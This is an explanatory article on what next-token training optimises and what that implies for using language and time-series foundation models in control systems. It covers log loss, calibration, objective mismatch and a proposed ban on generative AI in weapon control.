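# Next-token predictors as parts of control systems: what the training objective implies for safety

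## What next-token training optimises

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term because such a model is unfinished by itself but serves as a common base for many specialised models, which inherit its defects. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are the best-known kind. Researchers have also built foundation models for images, speech and protein sequences.

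Engineers are considering foundation models for control systems, which use feedback to run robots, vehicles, industrial plants and other equipment. How well a model suits this role depends partly on what its training selects for. Most of the knowledge in a large language model comes from next-token prediction, in which the model is given the beginning of a recorded sequence and assigns a probability to each possible next token.

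A token is the unit of data a model processes, typically a word or part of a word. The vocabulary, or full list of tokens, usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Training needs no human labels because the text itself contains the answers. A passage of five tokens gives four exercises, in each of which the model predicts the next token and the correct answer is the token that actually followed. Developers train a network this way on a very large corpus to produce a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training then uses examples or rewards to turn the base model into an assistant or an agent.

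### The log loss and its minimum

Predicting one token at a time may sound like a narrower task than modelling whole texts, but mathematically the two are the same. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

The probability of the sentence "the valve is open" is the probability that a text begins with "the", times the probability that "valve" follows "the", and so on to the end. A model that gets every factor right gets the probability of every possible text right.

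To compute the factors, the network produces one numerical score per vocabulary entry at each position, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive probabilities that add up to one. The log loss, or cross-entropy loss, at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 nats if that probability was one half and 4.61 nats if it was one in a hundred. During training, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, which can number in the hundreds of billions, in small steps that lower the average loss over the corpus.

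What would a perfect score look like? Write $P$ for the distribution that generates the data and $Q$ for the model's distribution. Adding and subtracting $\log P$ inside the expected loss gives the decomposition that *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) derives in two lines:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[-\log Q]=\mathbb{E}_{P}[-\log P]+\mathbb{E}_{P}\!\left[\log\frac{P}{Q}\right]=H(P)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

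The term $H(P)$ is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the text is even to someone who knows the true probabilities. Changing the model doesn't affect it, so training can lower the loss only by reducing the other term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from data to model. This divergence is never negative and equals zero only when $Q$ and $P$ are identical, so the ideal predictor reproduces the frequencies in the data. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) illustrates this with the phrase "The food was", after which the best model spreads its probability over "delicious", "expensive", "bland" and other continuations in the proportions in which writers use them.

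A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities. The logarithm is chosen because it has this property. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026), the log loss is essentially the only strictly proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to the event that occurred.

Real models fall short of the ideal, partly because they have to generalise. A table of the exact frequencies in the corpus would fit the training data perfectly but would be useless, since it would give zero probability to any sentence not in the corpus. A network avoids this by treating similar contexts similarly, so that what it learns from one carries over to others. As a result, the true distribution generally lies outside the family of distributions that the network can express (misspecification),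 and training at best finds the member of that family with the smallest divergence from the true distribution.

The loss alone is not enough to determine how far a model is from the optimum because, as Arora and Goyal (2023) point out in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, the entropy of human text cannot be measured directly from the corpus. A high loss on a word may mean that the model predicted poorly or that the word was hard to predict, and telling these apart requires a judgement about what people might have written there. Arora and Goyal estimate how much of the loss comes from each source using empirical scaling laws, which relate the loss to model size and data size. In the law they quote, the loss is a constant, which they interpret as the entropy of language, plus two terms that shrink as the model and its data grow. Under this law, increasing both tenfold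 roughly halves the part of the loss above the constant.

### What the optimum describes

Suppose that each word is one token and that a corpus contains the words "the valve is" many thousands of times. The next word is "open" in 70% of cases, "closed" in 20% and "stuck" in 10%. One model assigns probabilities that match these frequencies. Another assigns 98% to "open" and 1% to each of the others.

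| Next word | Share of cases | Loss in nats at 70/20/10 | Loss in nats at 98/1/1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | 70% | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| closed | 20% | 1.61 | 4.61 |
| stuck | 10% | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| Average over the corpus | | 0.80 | 1.40 |

The decided model has a slightly lower loss than the model that matches the corpus when the text continues with "open", and a much higher loss otherwise. Its average loss is 1.40 nats, against 0.80 for the matching model. No model can average below 0.80 nats, which is the entropy of the three-way choice. The gap of about 0.6 nats is the KL divergence.

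Training penalises a model heavily for omitting anything that people write and only weakly for including things that they do not. A model that gave "stuck" a probability of zero would incur an infinite loss the first time the word appeared. A model that gave 5% of its probability to a word that never follows, such as "purple", would increase its loss by only 0.05 nats. Aboulalaâ connects this asymmetry with hallucination, the production of plausible but false output.

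Next-token training rewards matching the frequencies of words, which is also a different task from naming the next word correctly as often as possible. A system judged only on how often it names the right word should choose "open" every time, and would be right 70% of the time. One that draws its word at random in the proportions 70/20/10 would be right 54% of the time. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, call the first task distribution estimation and the second response prediction, and note that a model ideal for one is in general wrong for the other.

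There is a larger gap between the distribution of words and the distribution of events. The 70% figure reflects what people write about valves, not how often valves are open, and still less the state of the valve on a particular pipe. Wagner and Abend observe that the two distributions would match only if the training data consisted entirely of accurate reports, in proportion to how often the events occur. But people mention what is unusual or troublesome and leave out what everyone assumes, which is called reporting bias. Wagner and Abend cite the finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green. Similarly, a maintenance log may mention a valve only on the day it sticks.

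A token's probability also depends on wording. "Open", "fully open" and "in the open position" can all describe the same valve position, but the model divides probability among them as separate strings. The probability of the token "open" is therefore not even the total probability that the model gives to text asserting that the valve is open. Wagner and Abend recommend asking a model to state its estimate in its answer rather than reading the estimate off the token probabilities. This avoids confusing strings with events, but the accuracy of the stated estimate still has to be tested.

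The context can supply facts about this valve. If the text before "the valve is" includes a reading from a position sensor, the ideal predictor's probabilities shift, perhaps drastically, because people write different things after recording such a reading. This can make a capable model very useful. But high probability under the training distribution still means "typical, not correct", as Aboulalaâ puts it. The target is the text that would follow such a reading, so if the sensor has failed in a way that writers usually overlook, the ideal predictor's probabilities reflect the same oversight.

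### Training, generation and internal computation

The phrase "it only predicts the next token" can refer to the training loss, to how a finished model produces text, or to what happens inside the network. The arguments about each are different, and much confusion comes from applying a conclusion about one to another.

During training, the network predicts each token from the recorded text before it. When it predicts the tenth token, for example, its input is the nine tokens that a human wrote, even if the network would have given them almost no probability. This method, called teacher forcing, lets the computer score all positions in a passage at once. It also means that the network's predictions never affect its later input.

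During generation, no recorded text supplies the next token. The model computes probabilities for it, a separate rule selects one token (usually by a random draw, often after sharpening the distribution), and the program appends that token to the input and repeats. Suppose "stuck" has a probability of one in ten after "the valve is", and the draw selects it. The model's next probabilities are then those for text about a stuck valve. The continuation may describe corrosion and a call to the maintenance crew, which are consistent with a stuck valve but depend on that one draw. Small errors can lead to further errors in the same way, though researchers disagree about how much this happens.

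Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that both critics and defenders of next-token prediction overlook whether training produces an accurate predictor. Defenders point out that, by the chain rule, every distribution over sequences factors into next-token probabilities, so a sufficiently expressive next-token predictor could represent any behaviour, including careful planning. This is true, but it does not show that training will find such a predictor. Critics point to errors in generation, but their argument assumes that training has produced an accurate predictor, and Bachmann and Nagarajan constructed a task in which it does not.

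The task uses a star-shaped graph, with several paths leading out from a central node. The model receives the list of connections, the centre and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write out the nodes from centre to goal. A simple solution is to trace the path backwards from the goal. During training, however, teacher forcing shows the model the correct path up to the current position. The model can therefore predict every step after the first by looking up which node is connected to the last one, and it learns this shortcut. Only the first step requires looking ahead, and once the model has learned the shortcut, the later steps no longer help it learn the first. Models with two architectures failed the task on new graphs of the same kind they had trained on. Training the model to produce several future tokens without seeing the correct ones overcame the failure in some settings.

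The result shows that a model can have a low average loss and still fail at the one decision on which everything depends, because the easy tokens after that decision dominate the average. The task is artificial, and the result does not establish that large models cannot plan.

The internal computation is harder to determine because the loss depends only on the output probabilities. Parameters that produce the same probabilities get the same loss, however they compute them. People interpret what training produces in two ways.

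On one reading, the loss rewards surface statistics, and these are what the network learns. This view has become known as "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues. Arora and Goyal summarise it as the claim that all of a model's behaviour was already present somewhere in its training corpus. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) makes the more moderate claim that strong performance on individual tokens does not guarantee a coherent internal model of the world.

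On the other reading, predicting text well requires modelling the processes that produced it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that good next-token prediction means understanding the reality behind the token. Arora and Goyal make the case with a sentence in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". Readers know that "they" are the councilmen, although grammar allows either. If a model is asked who feared violence and splits its probability evenly between the two, it incurs a loss of 0.69 nats, all of it avoidable. Ambiguous pronouns are common in English, so a model that never learned to resolve them would incur avoidable losses throughout the corpus. Lowering the loss far enough requires correcting such mistakes, which in this example depends on knowing something about councils and demonstrations.

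The clearest experimental support comes from small networks and artificial data, where the process behind the tokens is known exactly. For example, a source might emit 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeat. An observer who joins midway and sees "01" knows that the random digit comes next, while one who sees "10" cannot tell whether the 0 was the random digit or the start of a new cycle. Both should give even odds for the next token, but their predictions for later tokens should differ. The observer's probabilities over the hidden stages of the source are called a belief state. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) sets out the theoretical claim that a network that minimises next-token loss must represent the whole range of possible futures, and hence such belief states.

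Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on sequences from sources of known structure. They then calculated the correct belief state for every input and looked for a linear map from the network's internal activity to those belief states. For a source with three hidden states, the belief states should in theory form a fractal, and this fractal appeared in the trained network's activity. It emerged gradually during training and disappeared when the researchers shuffled which belief state was paired with which input. A second source had 36 belief states, many of which imply the same next-token probabilities. The network still represented these states differently. Distances in its internal activity closely matched those between belief states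 ($R^2=0.95$) but only loosely matched those between next-token predictions ($R^2=0.31$).

Networks trained only on next tokens can learn more about the hidden source than predicting the very next token requires, but the loss does not determine what form that information takes. In *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), transformers that predicted random walks on a grid formed a readable map of the walker's situation at a particular stage of processing. Recurrent networks, an older architecture, reached the same optimal loss without isolating such a map as a separate stage. Prediction can therefore produce models of the underlying process, but a good loss does not prove that it has produced a particular one. These experiments do not establish that a language model has an accurate model of, say, a distillation column, which it has learned about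 mainly from what people have written.

### What post-training changes

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same log loss, but on instructions paired with good responses that developers have written or selected. This moves the model's output distribution away from text at large and towards helpful answers. If the examples include operators' questions about valves followed by "I would need the position reading", the model will tend to answer such questions that way, because it has learned what text a good assistant produces.

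Training by reward changes the objective itself. A score, from human preferences or from an automatic check, now applies to a complete response, and the algorithm raises the expected score. As Wagner and Abend note, the score by itself would be highest if the model put all its probability on the single best response, and developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the earlier model. With $r$ for the reward, $Q_0$ for the model before this stage and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty, the usual objective and its solution are

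$$\max_Q\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}[r]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q_0),\qquad Q(y)\propto Q_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

In the valve example, a reward of 1 for "open" and 0 for the other words, with a penalty of $\beta=0.5$, would change the probabilities from 70/20/10 to roughly 95/4/2. This change would happen without any new evidence about the valve or any new text about valves. The 95% depends on the frequency in the corpus, the size of the reward and the designer's choice of $\beta$, so it can no longer be read as a frequency. This is one reason to recheck calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, after post-training.

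Under this formula, a response that has almost no probability under the base model stays improbable unless its reward is very large. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes this stage as redistributing probability within the distribution that pretraining produced, and finds that the base model's distribution strongly affects the outcome.

Evidence from inside the network is consistent with this. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) compares three small open Qwen base models with their post-trained versions. When the models were given tokens from an artificial source they had never encountered, their belief state about the source could be recovered almost equally well before and after post-training. In a further experiment, reward training on two of the base models amplified the log-odds of their predictions ten to twenty times when nothing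 anchored them to their original distribution. With the anchor in place, the log-odds returned to the base model's. These models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and reward training on long tasks may change a model more than it did here.

### Terms from control engineering

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *Control System* defines the term as a system that uses deliberate manipulation to bring a variable to a prescribed value. Engineers call the physical system under control the plant, whether it is a factory, an aircraft or a tank of water. Sensors measure the plant, and actuators, such as motors, switches and control valves, act on it. The controller uses the sensors' measurements to compute what the actuators should do.

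In a control loop, the controller receives a measurement, compares it with the desired value (the setpoint), and sends a command to the actuators. It then receives a new measurement that reflects both the command and anything else that has affected the plant. In a house with a thermostat, the setpoint is the temperature on the dial and the actuator is the switch that turns the heating on. Åström and Murray (2008) add in *Feedback Systems* that a good thermostat turns the heating off slightly before the room reaches the setpoint, because heat keeps arriving after the switch opens.

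Disturbances, such as an open window or a sudden load on an engine, push the plant away from the setpoint. In Åström and Murray's basic sense, a loop is stable if bounded disturbances produce bounded errors. Feedback can stabilise an unstable plant. The Wright brothers' aircraft was unstable by itself, and flew because the pilot corrected it continuously. Feedback can also cause instability, since a correction that is too strong or too late can set off oscillations or a runaway. Stability therefore depends on both the plant and the controller, and Åström and Murray warn that reasoning about either one separately can mislead, because each continually changes the other's input.

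## How the objective differs from that of narrower predictive models

Control engineers relied on predictions long before language models existed, for example in thermostats that switch off the heating before the room reaches the set temperature. Each of their predictors typically forecasts one specified quantity, and its designer can usually say how large its errors may be and under what conditions.

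### Three narrow predictors

System identification is the practice of fitting a model of the plant to measurements. To model a small tank of water with an electric heater, an engineer varies the heater's power, records the temperature every minute, and fits the two coefficients of an equation such as

$$x_{t+1}=0.95\,x_t+0.4\,u_t$$

where $x_t$ is the water's temperature above its surroundings in °C and $u_t$ is the heater's power in kilowatts. The fit minimises the gap between predicted and measured temperatures, so the error is in degrees. The model is valid for the powers and temperatures that the engineer tried. If the noise in the measurements meets certain assumptions, statistical theory gives confidence intervals for both coefficients, and the engineer can design a controller that is stable for every plant within them.

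A Kalman filter estimates the present state of a plant by combining such a model with noisy sensors. Suppose the model predicts 80°C with an error variance of 4, and a sensor with an error variance of 1 reads 83°C. The filter gives the sensor four times the weight of the model because the sensor is more reliable, and it estimates 82.4°C with a variance of 0.8, or a typical error of about 0.9°C. The variances do not depend on the readings, so an engineer can calculate them before the plant runs. They are correct only if the plant behaves as the linear model assumes and the noise has the assumed size. If the sensor drifts by five degrees, the estimate drifts with it while the calculated variance stays at 0.8.

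A load forecaster predicts electricity demand. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (Za'ter and Hodge, 2026) expresses the forecaster's error as a percentage of peak demand. In a zone with a peak of 10 gigawatts, an error of 3% is 300 megawatts, which an operator can compare with the available reserve. The bound on the forecaster's error is only empirical. If its 90% intervals contained 90% of past outcomes, they should keep doing so as long as customers and weather resemble those in the training data.

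| Predictor | What it predicts | Unit of error | Operating range | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant model from system identification | The plant's response to an input | Physical units, such as °C | Inputs and states covered by the tests | Confidence intervals, given assumptions about noise |
| Kalman filter | The plant's current state | Physical units, with a variance | Conditions in which the model and noise variances hold | Error variance, calculable in advance |
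| Load forecaster | Demand at a future time | Megawatts, or percentage of peak | Grids, seasons and customers like those in the training data | Measured coverage of past intervals |
| Next-token predictor | Probabilities of the next token | Nats | Any text, with no stated limit | None on physical error |

The bounds become weaker further down the table, and the load forecaster, if it is a neural network, shares some of the language model's problems. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) contrasts explicit mathematical models of a system with models that exist only implicitly in learned parameters. It notes that the performance of learned models can degrade rapidly outside their training conditions, and that even minor changes in the data can matter.

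An engineer who wants a bound on a language model's error has to assume one. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, assume that the error $\delta$ satisfies $P(\|\delta\|>\varepsilon)\le\beta(\varepsilon)$, where $\beta$ limits how often errors larger than $\varepsilon$ occur. If the controller responds smoothly to the model's output, a bounded error causes a bounded disturbance, which control theory can handle. But Du and Chan call their result "a design template, not a theorem", and nothing in the model's training supplies $\beta$.

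### A loss without distance

The unit in the table's last row matters because nats do not measure how far a number is from the truth. Suppose the true reading of a gauge is 71. Model A gives a probability of 0.6 to 71 and 0.4 to 72. Model B gives 0.6 to 71 and 0.4 to 17. The log loss depends only on the probability given to the true reading, so both models lose $-\ln 0.6=0.51$ nats. The expected squared error is $0.4\times1^2=0.4$ for Model A and $0.4\times54^2\approx1{,}166$ for Model B. A controller would respond to 72 almost as it would to 71, but a reading of 17 might make it turn the heating on full.

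The result is the same if the models write the number digit by digit. Model A gives the 7 a probability of 1 and the following 1 a probability of 0.6, while Model B gives the 7 a probability of 0.6 and the following 1 a probability of 1. Each model's total loss is again 0.51 nats. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (Zuo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a key reason why language models remain unreliable when their output must be numerically precise.

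For some narrow predictors, a loss that ignores how far a wrong answer is from the right one is appropriate. Engineers commonly train fault classifiers with the log loss, since "worn bearing" and "blocked inlet" are not points on a scale. Applying the same loss to quantities causes problems, because the size of an error then matters.

The example may overstate how much trouble it causes that log loss ignores numeric distance. If real gauges often record a true 71 as 72 and almost never as 17, Model B will incur a large loss every time 72 appears in the data. With enough examples, a model trained with log loss therefore learns which errors are common, and hence which numbers are close together. *Decoding-based Regression* (Song and Bahri, 2025) acknowledges that the loss has no notion of numeric distance, but finds that small networks trained with it to write out numbers do as well on standard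 regression tasks as networks with conventional numerical outputs.

They also calculate the cost of learning distance from data. Suppose that a model learns the distribution $f$ of a quantity between 0 and 1 from $N$ examples, and writes each value as $k$ binary digits. If the model is flexible enough to fit any distribution over those digits, the expected error of the learned distribution, as an integrated squared difference from $f$, is approximately

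$$\frac{2^{-2k}}{12}\int_0^1 f'(y)^2\,dy+\frac{2^k}{N}$$

Each additional binary digit divides the first term, which comes from rounding, by four. It doubles the second term, because the same examples have to cover twice as many possible values. With 16,384 examples from a bell-shaped distribution, the best length was about five digits. With 1,024 examples and more than nine digits, the network did better than the formula predicts, possibly because networks tend to learn smooth distributions.

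Song and Bahri warn that a model may give a tiny probability to an enormous number. Suppose a model gives 71 a probability of 0.999 and, through a misplaced exponent, gives 71,000 the other 0.001. If the true value is 71, the log loss is only 0.001 nats, yet the mean of the model's distribution is about 142. The median is still 71, so an engineer can protect against such outliers by drawing many samples and taking the median, but a controller that uses a single sample could act on the outlier.

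Zuo and colleagues also changed the loss, adding a penalty that depends on how close the predicted numbers are to the correct one. With their standard setting and each number as a single token, the unweighted penalty would be about 0.2 for Model A and 0.45 for Model B. Adding the penalty improved accuracy in arithmetic, word problems, clock reading and chart reading. However, it levels off once a predicted number is more than about six away from the correct one, so an output of 700 would be penalized no more than an output of 17.

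*Beyond Token-level Supervision* (Chen, Tang et al., 2025) argues that penalties on individual tokens do not account for the size of the whole number. If the target is 100, then 101 and 200 each differ from it by one digit, even though 101 is much closer. Chen and colleagues took a model trained on the log loss and trained it further with a reward equal to the negative squared error of the completed number. This improved its predictions on a benchmark of over 100 regression tasks, although it may also narrow the model's output distribution. Later training can therefore partly correct the standard objective's failure to account for numerical distance. Robot models that encode motor commands as tokens have the same problem and can use similar corrections.

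### When the better predictor gives the worse controller

Measuring error in physical units does not guarantee good control either. In model-based reinforcement learning, a program learns a model of the plant from recorded transitions and then uses it to plan. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the two steps have different objectives:

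$$\text{training: }\max_\theta\sum_i\log p_\theta(s'_i\mid s_i,a_i)\qquad\text{control: }\max_{a_{t:t+T}}\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=t}^{t+T}r(s_i,a_i)$$

Training maximizes the probability that the model assigns to the recorded next state $s'$, given the preceding state $s$ and action $a$. The controller searches for the actions with the highest total reward $r$ over the next $T$ steps. Because the training objective does not include the reward, a model with a lower predictive loss can produce a worse controller, a problem called objective mismatch.

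Lambert and colleagues compared predictive accuracy with reward for 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. Models that were more accurate on data from expert runs tended to earn more reward, but accuracy on data from the whole range of possible states had no clear relationship with reward. They also searched for changes to the last layer of one cart model that would lower its reward without making its predictions worse. The reward fell from 176 to 98 while the model's likelihood on the validation data slightly improved. The drop resulted from a different plan at essentially one moment in the run.

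Lambert and colleagues looked for this failure deliberately, so their experiment shows that a better predictor can give a worse controller, but not how often this happens. Their models were also narrow models of physical states, and their loss accounts for the distance between predicted and actual states, so objective mismatch is not limited to language models.

A planner compares many sequences of actions and chooses the one with the highest predicted reward, so it may choose a sequence because the model is wrong about it. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) observe in *Mismatched No More* that an agent may seek out the few states in which an otherwise accurate model makes mistakes. Conversely, an inaccurate model can be harmless if the agent never enters the states where the model is wrong.

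Lambert and colleagues tried giving more weight to accuracy near the best trajectory. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best trajectory in advance, and models trained too narrowly around it failed when the cart strayed. Eysenbach and colleagues instead train the model and the controller on a single shared objective. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys many such proposals and describes the best way to learn a model as unresolved.

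Planners in logistics and finance face the same problem. Their standard practice, called predict-then-optimise, is to train a model to predict unknown quantities such as costs, and then make the decision that would be best if the predictions were true. Suppose an operator has to run one of two pumps, and pump 1 will cost €10 and pump 2 €11. A model that predicts €14 and €15 is wrong by €4 on each pump, but the operator who uses it still chooses the cheaper one. A model that predicts €10.60 and €10.40 is wrong by only €0.60 on each, but the operator who uses it chooses pump 2 and pays €1 too much.

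That extra euro is the decision regret. For true costs $c$, predicted costs $\hat c$, a cost function $f$ and the decision $w^*$ that looks best under given costs, *DFF* (2025) gives the formula

$$\mathrm{DR}(c,\hat c)=f(w^*(\hat c),c)-f(w^*(c),c)$$

In *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (2017), Elmachtoub and Grigas proposed training the predictor on the quality of the decisions that result from its predictions. This is difficult to do directly because a small change in a prediction usually leaves the decision unchanged but occasionally switches it abruptly, so the loss has no useful gradient. They therefore derived a smoother substitute loss that can handle problems with a linear objective. It improved results substantially in tests on shortest paths and investment portfolios, especially when the model was misspecified. A misspecified model cannot avoid errors, but training it with a loss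 based on decisions shifts those errors to where they harm the decisions least.

*Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026) describes predict-then-optimise as still the dominant approach in many applications. It is simple and modular, and the same forecast can serve several decisions, whereas a predictor trained on the loss from one decision may be poor for another. Next-token training is the most general approach because it applies the same loss to every text, whatever the model is later used for. It therefore cannot give more weight to the errors that would matter in a particular plant.

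### What breadth adds

Generality has advantages, because narrow predictors also fail outside their range, sometimes without warning. The equation for the tank predicts that the water will settle 80 degrees above its surroundings with 10 kW of heating, and 120 degrees above with 15 kW. In an open tank in a normal room, the water would boil before it got that hot, but the equation has no term for boiling, so nothing in its output shows that the second prediction is wrong.

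A model trained on a broad corpus has learned from many descriptions of boiling water, scaled-up heaters, failed sensors and operators who misread a dial, so no designer had to list these situations. It can also use information that a conventional forecaster has no input for, such as a technician's note. Chen and colleagues describe regression models that take free-form text as input and report that researchers have applied them to industrial prediction. However, the model does not necessarily give accurate numbers for situations that people often write about.

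Time-series foundation models offer much of this breadth without using text. Developers train them on large collections of numerical series from many fields, and users apply them to new series without further training, which is called zero-shot use. Amazon's original Chronos was a next-token predictor. As Za'ter and Hodge describe it, Chronos converts values into tokens and learns to predict them with the log loss. Its successor, *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026), instead divides each series into short numerical segments and learns by quantile regression, in which the loss grows with the distance between forecast and outcome. At the 90% quantile, forecasting 61 when the true value is 71 gives a loss of 9, and forecasting 81 gives a loss of 1. The loss therefore has a unit, and it can be larger for a forecast that is too low than for one that is too high by the same amount.

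Chronos-2 gets some of its breadth from synthetic training data. Ansari and colleagues generated artificial systems in which several variables affect one another, immediately or after a delay, so that the model would learn to infer such relationships from a series' recent history. On a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, Chronos-2 improved on a simple seasonal baseline by about 12 percentage points more than the best model trained for the task did. The developer ran this evaluation itself, but *t0* (2026), a report on a competing model, also states that the best time-series foundation models now beat tuned task-specific ones on public benchmarks.

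Independent results on energy data are mixed. *FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 54 energy datasets, with additional inputs such as weather. Zero-shot Chronos-2 had a median normalised error of 0.472, compared with 0.611 for XGBoost and 0.696 for random forests, even though these two widely used narrow methods had been trained on each dataset's full history.

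Za'ter and Hodge reached a less favourable conclusion for the Texas grid. They tested five foundation models zero-shot on forecasting the next day's load, and the average errors ranged from 7.8% to 12.3% of peak, which Za'ter and Hodge consider far too high for operating a grid. After further training on a year of local data, the best model's error fell to 2.8%, compared with 3.1% for the best narrow transformer and 3.8% for a long short-term memory network, an older design trained only on the local data. With a fifth of the local data, the gap between the foundation model and the older network widened, with errors of 5.1% and 9.2%. These foundation models were older than Chronos-2, and in this test they received only past load, without weather data. Broad training appears to help most where local records are short, and training on local data still reduces error substantially.

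An accurate forecast can also have misleading uncertainty estimates. Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026), in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, checked how often outcomes fell outside 80% intervals, which should happen 20% of the time. For traffic counts half an hour ahead, outcomes fell outside the intervals from TimesFM, a Google foundation model, about 93% of the time. For Chronos-2 and another foundation model, TiRex, the rate was within six percentage points of 20%.

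PatchTST, the narrow model in the comparison, did almost as badly as TimesFM, missing about 90% of outcomes. Michael and colleagues conclude that training for one task does not produce uncertainty estimates that hold over long horizons. Their evidence is limited because they kept PatchTST very small to match the speed of the other models, and the two-hour traffic record has room for only two test windows at this horizon. But it shows that neither narrow nor broad training guarantees calibration, so an engineer has to check it for each model, plant and horizon.

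Forecasting models of this kind mostly predict what will happen, whereas a controller needs predictions of what will happen *if* it takes a certain action. Like a plant model, a learned world model provides these by predicting the next state from the current state and a proposed action. It learns the dynamics from experience, so an engineer does not have to write down the equations. Its errors have physical units if it predicts positions or temperatures, but a small loss may have no clear physical meaning if it predicts images or its own internal codes.

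Broad world models can still have an objective mismatch. According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), developers typically train world models to minimise single-step error, and such errors can compound over longer predictions. The mismatch is often tolerable when an agent practises one task in an unchanging environment, because the model needs to be accurate only in the states the agent visits. After a sudden change, the agent depends on predictions for states it has rarely visited, and the model's errors there begin to matter.

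## The case against using these models in safety-critical control

A system is safety-critical if its failure could injure or kill someone. Engineers normally have to justify a limit on how often such a system will fail dangerously before it runs. Next-token training does not provide a limit on physical error, so some engineers conclude that generative models, which produce text, images or other content, should not be used in safety-critical control for now.

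### Cummings's proposed moratorium

In the 2025 NeurIPS position paper *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Mary Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues that generative AI should not control, direct or guide any weapon until researchers can model and predict its hallucinations. She applies the same rule to every other safety-critical system.

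She accepts proven automation, such as the autopilots that keep drones level. To show what a generative model would have to add, she divides the reasoning an autonomous system needs into four levels, each depending on the ones before it.

| Level | What it involves | Example for a drone |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Automatic sensing and movement | Keeping balanced in flight |
| Rule | Following stored procedures | Staying within an area and taking pictures |
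| Knowledge | Judgement when no rule fits the situation | Changing course when a hostile jet interferes |
| Expertise | Imagining outcomes when much is unknown | Deciding whether a factory is a legitimate target |

Autopilots and narrow machine learning handle skill-based and rule-based tasks reliably enough for commercial drones to fly routinely. No drone yet has the knowledge or expertise to cope with high uncertainty, so people supervise them remotely. In 2023, a Russian jet dumped fuel on a US MQ-9 drone and damaged its propeller. The drone had no rules for protecting itself, time delays kept its remote crew from intervening, and the US Air Force lost it.

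Cummings's example of expertise comes from the 1991 Gulf War, when US forces bombed an Iraqi factory with an English sign identifying it as a baby milk plant. The US said the sign was a ruse and the factory made biological weapons, and people still debate whether it was a legitimate target. Anyone deciding whether to bomb it had to consider what the factory had produced before, whether the Iraqis could have converted it, and why the sign was in English.

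Language models attract developers because they seem to offer these higher levels of reasoning. Cummings argues that they imitate human reasoning without reasoning consistently, and that their hallucinations add uncertainty to situations that are already the most uncertain. A vision system that confidently labels a truck as a tank may do little harm on a reconnaissance flight, but on an armed drone the same error could kill the truck's driver.

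She then places AI systems on a grid. The vertical axis is safety-criticality, the likelihood that a failure would kill or severely injure someone. The horizontal axis is non-determinism, the tendency to give different answers to the same input. A robot vacuum cleaner that follows a fixed pattern is low on both. A video game that tracks the player's body is highly non-deterministic, but its mistakes hurt nobody. Self-driving cars are high on both axes, and generative AI in weapons is highest on both.

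The grid is a better guide to how much harm an error could do than to how likely an error is. A deterministic controller can make the same dangerous mistake every time, and much of a language model's randomness is a setting that its developers choose. Cummings acknowledges that a quantitative estimate of uncertainty could replace the horizontal axis, but there are no public data on generative AI in weapons to base one on.

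In her view, human supervision would not remove the danger. Operators who receive a lot of false information under time pressure become overloaded and may then follow the machine's recommendations without question, a tendency known as automation bias. A weapon can also act too fast for a person to intervene. Generative AI also has not had the long testing that exposed the weaknesses of earlier military systems. Modern drones had 30 years of military research and development before their first deployment in 1995, compared with four years for self-driving cars and none for generative AI.

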